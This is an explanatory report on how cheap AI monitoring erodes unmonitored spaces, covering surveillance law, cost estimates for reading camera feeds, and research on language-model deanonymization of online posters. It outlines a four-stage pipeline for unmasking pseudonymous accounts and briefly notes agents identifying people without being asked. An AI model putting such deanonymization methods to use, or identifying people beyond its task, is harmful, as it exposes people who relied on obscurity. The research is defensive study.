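# Preserving unmonitored human spaces as AI monitoring becomes cheap and pervasive

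## What an unmonitored space is and what has protected it

An unmonitored space is a physical or digital setting where nobody records what people say and do, or where outsiders cannot in practice interpret the record and tie it to anyone. Kitchen tables and park benches are usually unmonitored. Such places were once so common that few people thought of preserving them. Watching someone took up another person's working hours, and there were never enough of those to watch everyone. Artificial intelligence can now do much of the listening, looking and cross-checking that used to require paid staff.

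One example of an unmonitored space is a union meeting where twenty warehouse workers talk in the back room of a pub about whether to strike. In *US v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which police fixed a GPS tracker under a suspect's Jeep and followed it for four weeks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted a list of plainly private trips that included the by-the-hour motel, "the union meeting" and the mosque.

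The absence of a camera is not enough to make the back room unmonitored. The workers' phones report their position to the phone company. The landlord overhears a sentence while collecting glasses, a neighbour across the road sees who goes in, and one of the twenty may be talking to management. Even so, a meeting like this one used to be unmonitored in practice, unless the employer thought it worth paying for a spy. The scraps of information existed, but using them against anyone at the table took several more steps, each of which required effort.

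### The monitoring chain

Observation has its full effect on the people in a room only after five steps, which together make up the monitoring chain. The first is sensing, when a microphone, camera or human ear picks something up. The second is storing, because a remark that nobody writes down or remembers is lost. The third is interpreting, when a person or machine works out, for example, that "the fourteenth" in two hours of pub noise is the date of a walkout. The fourth is identifying, which attaches a name to the voice. The fifth is acting, such as when an employer cuts the organiser's shifts or a police officer opens a file.

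Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes a future system that would carry out nearly the whole sequence without human help. It would notice a person littering or jaywalking, store the observation, attach it to that person's government record and alert the authorities, and the fine would arrive at once. Interpreting used to be the slow step. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) identifies the new development as the ability to ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. A European official whose country uses such a tool was delighted to be able to "look for behaviour, not objects".

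The order of identification and interpretation can vary. A number-plate reader identifies the car first, and the interpretation (that the car is outside the union hall every Tuesday) may come later or not at all.

The chain also helps with a puzzle that Hartzog and Selinger raise in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015): why complaints about surveillance seem to have so little in common. People object to drones because drones can see into places the naked eye could not, and to covert photographs in public because a photograph records a moment that would otherwise have passed. They object to face recognition because nobody can leave their face at home, and to plate readers because thousands of harmless sightings together reveal a pattern. These complaints are about sensing, storing, identifying and interpreting, in that order. Hartzog and Selinger argue that they all concern the effort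 it takes to find or understand information. That effort can be required at any link in the chain.

### Why "unmonitored" comes in degrees

People in a room escape the consequences of being monitored, at least for the time being, if any step between their speech and its use against them is blocked. A thick wall can keep a listener from hearing them, an unfamiliar dialect can keep the listener from understanding them, and a rule can forbid an employer to use what a spy reports.

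As a made-up example, suppose each of the five steps succeeds half the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. A remark in the back room then has a (1/2)⁵, or one in 32, chance of coming back to hurt the speaker. If interpreting and identifying always succeeded and the other steps stayed the same, the chance would rise to one in eight, even without any extra microphones.

How well a speaker is protected depends on which link is missing. If nothing picked up the conversation, no later technology will recover it. A recording that nobody has had time to play is much less safe, because it can be kept until reviewing it takes little effort. Sotomayor made this point about location records, which a government can store and mine years later. When only the last link is missing, the watcher already knows what was said, and the speaker depends on the watcher's restraint or on a law that enforces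 it.

### Privacy, secrecy, anonymity and practical obscurity

People use several words for what the workers have in that room, and the words mean different things. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) uses a common definition of privacy, the ability to control information about oneself. A worker who tells the other nineteen about a sick child still has privacy if the news stays with them. Secrecy means outsiders do not know the fact at all, as when only the committee knows a strike date. The writer of an unsigned leaflet on the canteen table has anonymity, because everyone can read the leaflet without knowing who wrote it.

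Practical obscurity is protection that exists only because finding or piecing together the information takes too much work. For example, dozens of passers-by saw the workers walk to the pub, but nobody has collected their sightings.

American courts have tended to equate privacy with secrecy. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who writes on the blog TeachPrivacy, calls this the "secrecy paradigm", the view that only the exposure of something hidden can invade privacy. He objects that people buy medicines and leaf through books in front of strangers and still expect to be "just another face in the crowd". Sotomayor agreed in *Jones* that the law should stop treating secrecy as a condition of privacy.

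The phrase "practical obscurity" entered American law in a dispute over one man's criminal record. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the public-record matters on the "rap sheet" of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime. The FBI refused, although the correspondent could have got arrest information from local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. In *DOJ v. Reporters Comm. for Free Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FBI because a compiled record threatens privacy in a way that the same facts scattered across many courthouses do not. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a computer can store information that would otherwise have been forgotten long before a person turned eighty, when the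 FBI discarded rap sheets.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told federal agencies to apply the new standard to every such question of public availability under the freedom of information law. Hartzog and Selinger call the ruling the high point so far of the legal argument from obscurity, and they find similar reasoning only occasionally outside that law. One example is a 2008 New York decision against a county executive who had posted the names and mugshots of people arrested for drunk driving on an online "Wall of Shame". The arrests were public record, but the judge objected to the scope and permanence of publishing them on the internet.

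Hartzog and Selinger argue that online information is obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, unprotected access, identification of the person, and clarity of meaning. The more of these it lacks, the more obscure it is. They think most arguments about government surveillance are about keeping it "hard but possible", since few people want to make it impossible for the state to find anything out.

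### The kinds of space, and who is kept out

The settings that people have treated as unmonitored differ in where the chain breaks and in what has kept it broken.

| Space | Where the chain usually breaks | Main protection | Who may still be watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Sensing: walls and curtains | Law, custom and cost | Family, neighbours, any device with a microphone |
| Secret ballot | Identifying: the paper carries no name | Law | Officials, who know who voted but not how |
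| Lawyer's office | Acting: courts generally refuse to hear what the client said | Law | The lawyer; a phone company that logs the call |
| Confessional | Sensing and acting: one listener, who owes silence | Custom and church law, often state law too | The priest |
| Informal meeting | Storing: nobody takes notes | Cost | Informers, the landlord, phones on the table |
| Pseudonymous forum | Identifying: a handle stands in for a name | Cost | Every reader; the site's operator, who may be able to trace the writer |
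| Encrypted chat | Interpreting: the carrier sees scrambled text | Cost, which mathematics makes enormous | Anyone holding a participant's phone, and software running on it |
| Cash purchase | Identifying: banknotes do not name the buyer | Cost and custom | The shopkeeper and the shop's camera |

The secret ballot is a case of anonymity, since the people counting can read every ballot but cannot tell whose it is. The pseudonymous forum is a remnant of an earlier internet that Lessig, in *Internet Code Needs To Be Privacy-Centered*, remembers as a "relatively anonymous default infrastructure for unmonitored communication". Lessig expected commerce and government to replace that infrastructure with a traceable one. Encrypted chat here means end-to-end encrypted chat, in which only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt a message, so the service carrying it cannot read it.

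The last column is there because a space is always closed to particular watchers, who might be the state, an employer, a company selling a service, the neighbours, or now an AI system. Neighbours can't read a workplace messaging channel, but the employer can. Cash hides a purchase from the bank, though a village shopkeeper may well know the buyer's family. A living room that the police cannot enter without a warrant may contain a speaker that sends sound to its manufacturer.

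*Naked in the Sunlight* (2021), a chapter on privacy in the digital world, points out that companies gather data for their own purposes, largely marketing, and that government then mines it. The chapter calls this a "public–private surveillance partnership". A space that is closed to the state but open to a company may therefore not stay closed to the state for long.

The AI system differs from the others on the list. An assistant that transcribes a meeting, or reads the messages on a phone to summarise them, works at the one point where the text is not encrypted, so encryption does not keep it out. No human may ever look at the result, and some people will feel that nobody has watched them. But the software has sensed and interpreted the conversation, and may have stored it with names attached. The only remaining step is for someone to see the information or act on it, and whoever controls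 the system can make that happen. If the system can send reports or act on its own, it can also complete that step itself.

### The panopticon

People also behave as if they are being watched when they cannot tell whether they are, and the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison around that uncertainty in the late eighteenth century. *The Polyopticon* (Sherman, 2022) describes this prison, the panopticon, as a ring of cells around a central tower. The inspector can see into every cell, while the prisoners can see the tower but not one another. Bentham worked out where to put the lanterns so that no shadow would reveal the inspector's movements. Since prisoners never know whether anyone is looking, they assume that someone always is. In *Discipline and Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the panopticon as a symbol of modern institutions in general.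 He described this kind of surveillance as "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action", with inmates coming to police their own behavior.

Sherman thinks the panopticon is a faulty model for AI in cities, where sensors feed many separate systems and there is no single tower. Simon, in *Rethinking Privacy*, accuses Foucault of a kind of guilt by association, condemning an ambiguous modern practice because it resembles a cruel one. Both are fair warnings against treating every camera as a prison, but the narrower point about uncertainty does not depend on there being one tower. The design also bears on AI because it was a way of saving on guards. One inspector cannot look into every cell at once, so Bentham relied on prisoners not knowing when they were being watched, and he wanted the inspector in the tower most of the time to keep the threat credible. Software that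 can look into every cell at once does not need that uncertainty.

### Cost, law and custom

Law, custom and cost kept these spaces unmonitored, and cost mattered most. Laws set rules on searches, on the ballot and on what clients tell lawyers, and many countries' constitutions protect the home. By custom, decent people do not open other people's letters, and residents who resent snooping make life hard for the police who try it. On the importance of cost, Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion in the same U.S. Supreme Court case about the Jeep that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

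Public roads are a good test of that claim, because American law offered so little protection there. The Court had held in 1983 that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy when travelling from one place to another, and the majority in *Jones* noted that its past cases would seem to allow the police to watch a car for four weeks by eye. Still, hardly anyone was watched this way. Alito estimated that it would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aerial support, which only an unusually important investigation could justify.

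Listening at the door of a confessional or a lawyer's office takes little effort or money, however, so the cost of monitoring cannot be what has kept those conversations confidential. Law and custom protected a small number of rooms that people had decided were important, while the cost of monitoring protected nearly everything else. Even the legal protections relied on that cost. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper on how much states can see of their citizens, observes that constitutional democracies built their privacy commitments for a world of physical searches, paper records and analog wiretaps.

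Surden calls this kind of protection "latent structural constraints", meaning barriers that arise from the state of technology and happen to stop people from doing something. A fence is also a structural constraint, but someone put it up on purpose, and Surden places encryption in the same category. The privacy of a closed bag is latent because nobody can see through the leather from across the street, so no law needs to forbid it. Such barriers are better than law in one way, because they prevent an act instead of threatening punishment afterwards. Police have to enforce a speed limit with fines, but they don't have to stop a car from going faster than a hundred miles an hour if it can't.

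But cost is a crude form of protection. It never protected anyone the state was willing to pay agents to watch, and it stopped useful inquiries along with harmful ones, such as a reporter's search through courthouse after courthouse for evidence about a defence contractor. The protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Surden gives the example of paper court files, which were full of bank details and social security numbers but open to anyone willing to visit the records office and read through thousands of pages. When courts put searchable files on public websites, the effect on the people named in them was much the same as if a legislature had repealed a privacy law.

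## How AI lowers the cost of watching and identifying people

Justice Alito thought that only an unusually important investigation could justify the cost of following a car for four weeks. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that a covert team in cars cost the FBI about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour. Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the study grew out of a congressional hearing where a congressman asked how GPS tracking differed from having an officer follow the suspect.

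The estimate starts with wages. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in salary and benefits and worked about 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent on foot, so a covert team needs about five, placed so that someone can follow the suspect in any direction. Five agents cost $250 an hour, and five cars add about $5 an hour each in running costs. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and requires a $40 monthly subscription.

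| Method | Per hour, one day | Per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper followed by one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper, a transmitter that agents follow from a few miles behind, cut the cost of covertly following someone by only a little over half, because two people still had to sit in a car. GPS trackers cut it much further because nobody had to be there. When the Supreme Court ruled on GPS tracking in 2012, the FBI had 3,000 trackers running. Covertly following that many people without them would have taken 15,000 agents, and the bureau had 13,785.

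Bankston and Soltani used these figures to propose a legal rule. Under it, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. American courts use that expectation to decide whether the constitution's limits on searches apply. The rule fits the Court's record. The justices let police follow beepers on public roads in the 1980s but later objected to the GPS tracker, which is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper over four weeks. But a threshold of five or a hundred times cheaper would have given the same results for those four-week figures. They admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary and offer cost as one factor among several.

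They also left out the cost of reviewing the data. The omission hardly matters for a car's position, because a computer can draw the route on a map. But reviewing was most of the work of monitoring a month of video or conversation, and AI reduces that cost.

### Reading every camera in the United States

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) tried to estimate what that work would cost for a whole country. He assumed in March 2026 that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model looks at one frame from each of them every ten seconds. Each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for what a model reads. A good open model that can interpret images costs $0.10 per million tokens.

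One frame every ten seconds from a single camera adds up to about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 for an AI model to process. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

That works out to 3.6 cents per camera-hour, about the price of the cheapest phone tracking in 2014. An hour of an FBI agent's time costs roughly 1,400 times as much, though the comparison is loose because an agent, unlike a camera, can follow someone around a corner.

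The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps Patel's other figures.

| Change | Per camera, per year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| One frame a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| One frame a minute | $53 | $5.3 billion |
| 280 tokens a frame | $88 | $8.8 billion |
| 70 tokens a frame | $22 | $2.2 billion |
| $0.16 per million tokens | $505 | $50.5 billion |
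| $0.05 per million tokens | $158 | $15.8 billion |

According to Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, Gemini 3 models use 70 tokens for a frame of video by default and 280 when they have to read text or small details, which would presumably include number plates. Patel's 1,000 is therefore high for ordinary footage, and closer to the 1,120 that the guide lists for a still image. The price assumption is about right. Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, charges $0.16 per million tokens for a model that reads images, or $0.05 if the customer can wait up to a day for the answer. SiliconFlow's *Model Comparison* (2026) listed two similar models in May at $0.12 and $0.20.

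The frame rate a watcher needs depends on what they want to know. One frame a minute is enough to count the people outside a union hall, but it can miss someone walking past the camera, who may cross its view in less than ten seconds.

Patel's estimate covers only the cost of having the model read the images. If the model also wrote a 50-token note on each frame, that would add $126 per camera at Doubleword's immediate rate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of transmitting and storing 864 billion images a day and of following up on what the model finds. It assumes that the government can get the footage, though the cameras belong to many owners who would have to sell it, volunteer it or give it up under a court order. Patel gives no source for the figure of 100 million cameras.

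Anyone attempting the scheme might also be unable to buy enough computing, because it would need 600 billion tokens a minute. Google's services for outside developers were handling nearly 32 billion a minute in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A customer who wanted nineteen times that amount would not get it at the posted price. At 70 tokens a frame, the scheme would need 42 billion a minute, which is still more than that traffic but no longer absurd.

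### How fast the price is falling

Patel expects a given level of AI ability to get ten times cheaper every year, which would bring the bill down to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. The price of a fixed level of ability is the relevant measure because describing a street scene doesn't get harder as models improve.

Estimates of how fast the price is falling vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the score, but warned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 5 to 10 times a year. The slowest of these estimates for a given quality also uses the newest data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a fall of about 70 percent a year, or a little over threefold,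 in records up to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. Nearly all of that fall came from new models, since companies seldom cut the price of existing ones. Posted prices, which aren't adjusted for quality, fall more slowly still, halving about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026).

Some prices in 2026 fell much faster than that. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens read, about a month after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid per token fell 84 percent between early January and late November. Part of that fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, so it overstates how much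 cheaper the same work became.

Low prices may also be partly due to competition for customers, and they could rise again if companies are selling below cost. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the cost of renting AI chips rose during the year while token prices fell, and attributes the cheap tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

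If the cost fell tenfold every year, a bill of $31.5 billion would shrink to about $3 million by March 2030. It would be about $255 million at Zhang and colleagues' rate and about $2.5 billion at Du's. A steady tenfold yearly fall looks too optimistic, but a national government could afford any of the three bills.

### Putting names to pseudonyms

A note that a man in a red coat entered the union hall is of limited use until someone identifies him. AI has made identifying people cheaper too. The best evidence concerns deanonymization, which means working out who is behind a pseudonymous online account.

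In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named profiles on a public film site. Those ratings were structured data, but forum posts are free text, so a skilled investigator had to read them to work out who wrote them, and few people were worth that effort.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do an investigator's job of identifying people from their online posts. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles, leaving details such as employers, places and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who each user was.

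The agent named 226 of the 338 targets correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its recall, the share of all targets it named correctly, was 67 percent. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 percent (226 of 251). A system that answers only when its confidence is high has high precision and low recall. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. It took minutes to do work that might take a human investigator hours.

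To see where the ability came from, the researchers also built a larger system with four stages:

1. *Extract*: a model reads someone's posts and writes a short profile of what they reveal.
2. *Search*: software converts each profile into a list of numbers, arranged so that profiles with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks out the closest candidates.
3. *Reason*: a model compares the candidates with the target and chooses one, or none, and a stronger model then checks the choice.
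4. *Calibrate*: the system scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a threshold, which the attacker can raise to get fewer wrong names.

Researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, an updated version of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent of the matching accounts. This system's extraction and search stages alone found 4.4 percent. Adding the reasoning stage raised that to 45.1 percent, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist as an investigator would.

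The results on Reddit were much weaker. The researchers took 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones, and tried to match the two sets of posts using only their opinions of films. At 99 percent precision, they matched 2.8 percent. Almost half of the 9,781 had mentioned only one film in both places, which left little evidence for a match. Among those with ten or more films in common, the researchers matched 17 percent. In another test, they split each Reddit user's comment history in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and the system matched about a third of the pairs at 99 percent precision.

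These test subjects were easier to identify than most people. People who link to LinkedIn from a forum account aren't trying hard to hide, and even with the link removed, their posts probably reveal more about work and home than those of someone who is. The two halves of one Reddit history also resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for ordinary users, but argue that a careful system should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on theirs.

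That argument needs a qualification, which their own formula for precision supplies. Let π be the share of targets who have a matching account at all. Let T be the share of those whom the system matches correctly and F the share it matches wrongly. Let G be the share of people with no matching account for whom it names someone anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Suppose a system correctly matches 45 percent of the targets who have a match, wrongly matches 0.5 percent of them, and wrongly matches 1 percent of the targets who have none. Its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is 99 percent when everyone has a match, 83 percent when one in ten does and 31 percent when one in a hundred does. The attacker can compensate by raising the threshold for declaring a match. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their system could still find 9 percent of matchable Reddit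 users at 90 percent precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That requires wrongly matching no more than about one in a million of the targets without a match. They tested the system on 5,000 such targets, too few to measure an error rate that small.

Identifying people gets only modestly harder as the number of candidates grows. Recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with a thousand Hacker News users to 55 percent with 89,000. Extrapolating this trend gives about 45 percent for a million users, though that goes well beyond the data.

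### Later tests and possible defences

Follow-up work in 2026 again found high success on people with a lot of public information and low success elsewhere. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 imaginary interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit. The five best set-ups, two of which used models that anyone can download, named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 real, anonymized interviews published by the AI company Anthropic and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4 percent. The real figure may be higher, because they used a smaller model for these interviews and had no answer key.

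Other researchers have studied re-identification using data other than forum posts and interviews. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) concerns prompts that people send to a chatbot company without giving their names, and *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) concerns records of people's movements. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines cases where an agent identifies someone during a harmless analysis without being asked to.

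Lermen and colleagues considered several defences. Websites could limit how fast outsiders download posts, detect automated copying and stop offering bulk exports. AI companies could watch for customers unmasking people, or train models to refuse. The researchers are pessimistic about the AI companies' defences, because each stage of unmasking someone looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Refusals by a company's model also don't stop people from using a downloaded one.

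Changing an interview's text makes the interviewee somewhat harder to identify. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee. With the names of people, places and organisations masked, at least one model still succeeded in 85 percent of them, since a job description, a project and a span of years can together be enough to identify one person. Replacing telling details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75 to 34 percent, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right answer. Telling the models to protect privacy brought the rate down to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its searches, where the model's operator could read it.

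All of these edits make the text less useful. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that masks and rewrites revealing passages while keeping 72 to 76 percent of the text's usefulness. That may suit a research archive, but a forum post asking for advice about a rare illness is useless if the writer leaves out the illness.

### Reading old records with new tools

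Sotomayor's warning about stored location records applies to any data that an organisation can afford to keep but not yet to read. Patel notes that American agencies can already buy bank, phone and internet records in bulk, but have lacked the staff to go through them. Patel also recalls that the National Security Agency justified collecting the phone records of nearly every American on the grounds that some of them might prove relevant to a future investigation.

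Waiting to interpret footage makes it cheaper. If prices keep falling by 70 percent a year, a year of footage that costs $315 to interpret today will cost about $28 in two years. Stored footage is also cheaper to interpret than live footage at any given time, because nobody needs the results immediately. Doubleword charges less than a third as much for overnight processing as for immediate processing.

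Someone searching an archive can also skip most of it. A person who becomes interested in a union organiser in 2028 can retrieve only that organiser's messages from 2024. In September 2026, Google released a tool that lets a model load only the relevant parts of a long video, which PPC Land reports uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens. One advertised use is finding a single moment in many hours of footage.

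People whose old posts have been archived can't go back and be more careful. Lermen and colleagues built their split-history test from public copies of old Reddit comments, and deleting a comment today does not remove it from copies that others have already downloaded. Wen and Li's results suggest how quickly the same text can become more revealing. From their 143 interviews, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 with web search named 42 percent of the people, while a model the company released in 2026 named 95 percent from the same text. The newer model is probably also larger, so the gap is not all due to fifteen months of progress. But someone who decided in early 2025 that a text was safe to publish would have based that decision on what the weaker model could do.

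### What is still expensive or unreliable

The steep price falls apply to tasks that cheap models can do. Du finds no steady decline for the most capable models, partly because those that reason at length before answering cost about 31 times as much as those that don't. A cheap model can notice a crowd outside a building, but working out from months of guarded conversation that a group is planning a strike may need an expensive model running for a long time.

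AI is bad at identifying people who have left little trace. In Wen and Li's tests, search brought up the right person's name for at most 53 percent of the interviews. When it did, the models chose that name about nine times in ten, so the main difficulty is finding the person. Three of the models could name 15 to 28 percent of the people without search, from their training data, but this also depends on someone having written about them.

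The systems also misidentify people. When the right name was in the search results but the model failed to choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time. Confidence scores help with some models. Six were right in 89 to 97 percent of the cases where they reported high confidence. But with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers marked "high" were right only 44 percent of the time, while those marked "very high" were right 97 percent of the time. A watcher has no easy way to learn which labels to trust without known answers to check them against.

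Acting on the results still takes people, unless the watcher lets software impose the penalty. If a model analyzing footage from Patel's 100 million cameras flagged one frame in a million, it would produce 864,000 alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large police force could supply. Watching the same cameras directly around the clock, with one person per screen, would take 300 million people.

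## Where AI monitoring now reaches: streets, homes, workplaces and conversations

Patel's scheme for reading every camera in the United States has been calculated but not built. The systems in use in late 2026 cover less and are poorly connected, but some already run the whole monitoring chain, from sensing to acting.

### Streets

The largest American street-monitoring network tracks cars. Volunteers had mapped more than 135,000 licence-plate readers by September 2026, four out of five of them made by Flock Safety, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). Although that is only about one reader for every 740 cameras in Patel's estimate, a few readers on main roads can record most of the traffic in a small town. Flock also lets police departments share their data with departments across the country. *I'm Hearing About More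 Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes local officers running national searches on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Flock's cameras photograph each passing car, and the company stores the records and makes them searchable by plate or by the look of the vehicle. The police then find the registered owner and decide what to do. Flock says its plate readers do not identify the people in a car or record continuously. In August 2026, it cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven. Its other products collect more. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) reports that images of pedestrians and drone footage also end up in Flock's AI-searchable databases.

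Police have used the plate-reader network for personal reasons. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of more than 50 cases of unauthorized searches, many by men looking up wives, girlfriends and exes. In San Jose, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. More than 50 cities and counties cancelled or switched off their plate readers in the first eight months of 2026.

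The best evidence on protests comes from the search logs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, or fewer than one search in 10,000. The true number is probably higher, because the group relied on the reasons officers typed in, and an officer can type just "investigation".

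Government agents can now use face recognition to identify people on the street. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, write that ICE uses mass surveillance in immigration enforcement and against protesters. One of its tools is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an agent photograph someone's face and search for a match in government records. According to internal documents that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025, the app draws on about 200 million images. The app makes it easier to identify people, but it doesn't monitor crowds automatically because an agent still has to point the phone at someone in person.

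Fixed cameras can identify people as they pass. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests. Its system compares each face with a watchlist and deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match, which is most passers-by. Private owners also use face recognition. Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, has used it to turn away certain lawyers.

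Most cameras still store footage that nobody interprets. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says that London has cameras everywhere but no one watches what they record, as people discover when someone steals their bicycle.

China has gone furthest in connecting these systems. A 2022 *New York Times* analysis of more than 100,000 Chinese government bidding documents cited analysts' estimates that China had more than half of the world's nearly one billion surveillance cameras. Police in Fujian province estimated that their system held 2.5 billion face images at any one time. Police in the city of Zhongshan wanted devices that could record sound within 300 feet of a camera. Bidding documents show what the police wanted to buy, and some of it may work badly or not at all. The documents also predate AI models that can answer questions about footage, so they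 probably understate what the same cameras can do in 2026.

### Homes and bystanders

Residents buy most of the devices that monitor their homes, and those devices often record other people, as when a doorbell camera points at the street. In December 2025, Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, introduced Familiar Faces, which lets owners put names to regular visitors, who may never learn that the camera recognises them. Another Ring feature uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from neighbours' cameras. Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers noticed that the same method could find a person. Within days, Ring and Flock dropped a plan that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage.

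Smart speakers listen for a wake word and send the company what follows, along with anything they mistake for the wake word. They also pick up other talk in the room but normally don't record it. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings off its servers.

Some wearable devices also record everyday conversations. Bee, a company that Amazon bought in 2025, makes a wristband that listens all day and turns the wearer's conversations into notes. Bee said it discards the audio and keeps the transcript. The transcript still shows what people said, and it is easier to search than a recording. The wearer can consent to this, but other people in the conversation may not know about it.

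AI glasses do the same for sight. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. The glasses show a small light when they are filming, but 404 Media found a hobbyist who would disable it for about $60. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a pair to a face-search website and a language model, and found strangers' names and sometimes their home addresses within minutes. They built the system as a warning and did not release the software. But because every component was already available to buy, their project is stronger evidence of what a determined person can do than most laboratory results.

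Wi-Fi sensing is at an earlier stage. Radio waves bounce off bodies, so a person moving through a room changes the signal between a router and the devices connected to it. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported in 2025 that they could use these changes to tell 197 volunteers apart with almost perfect accuracy, even if the volunteers carried no phone. They used feedback that ordinary devices send to the router unencrypted, so an eavesdropper would not need special hardware. But the system had to learn each volunteer's pattern first, and it was tested on a laboratory walkway, which is a much simpler setting than a home shared by several people and a pet.

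The products on sale do far less. Comcast, an American internet provider, offers customers a feature that detects movement between the router and a few household devices, such as a printer. It can tell that someone is moving in the house, but not who or what they are doing. But Comcast's terms allow it to give this information to the police, and whether anyone was home on a given night can matter a great deal in an investigation.

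A conversation in a kitchen without such devices remains about as private as it was in 1990, provided that no guest is wearing one.

### Workplaces

Employers often control every stage of monitoring. They own the laptop and the messaging system, know which employee is logged in, and can dismiss that employee.

Estimates of how common workplace monitoring is depend on what the survey counts. For a 2025 study, the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Ninety percent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Those figures include scheduling programs, so they overstate surveillance. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Chartered Management Institute, about a third of managers said their employer monitored staff's online activity, and about one in seven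 said it recorded or reviewed their screens. These figures may be too low, since managers may not know about all the monitoring their employer does.

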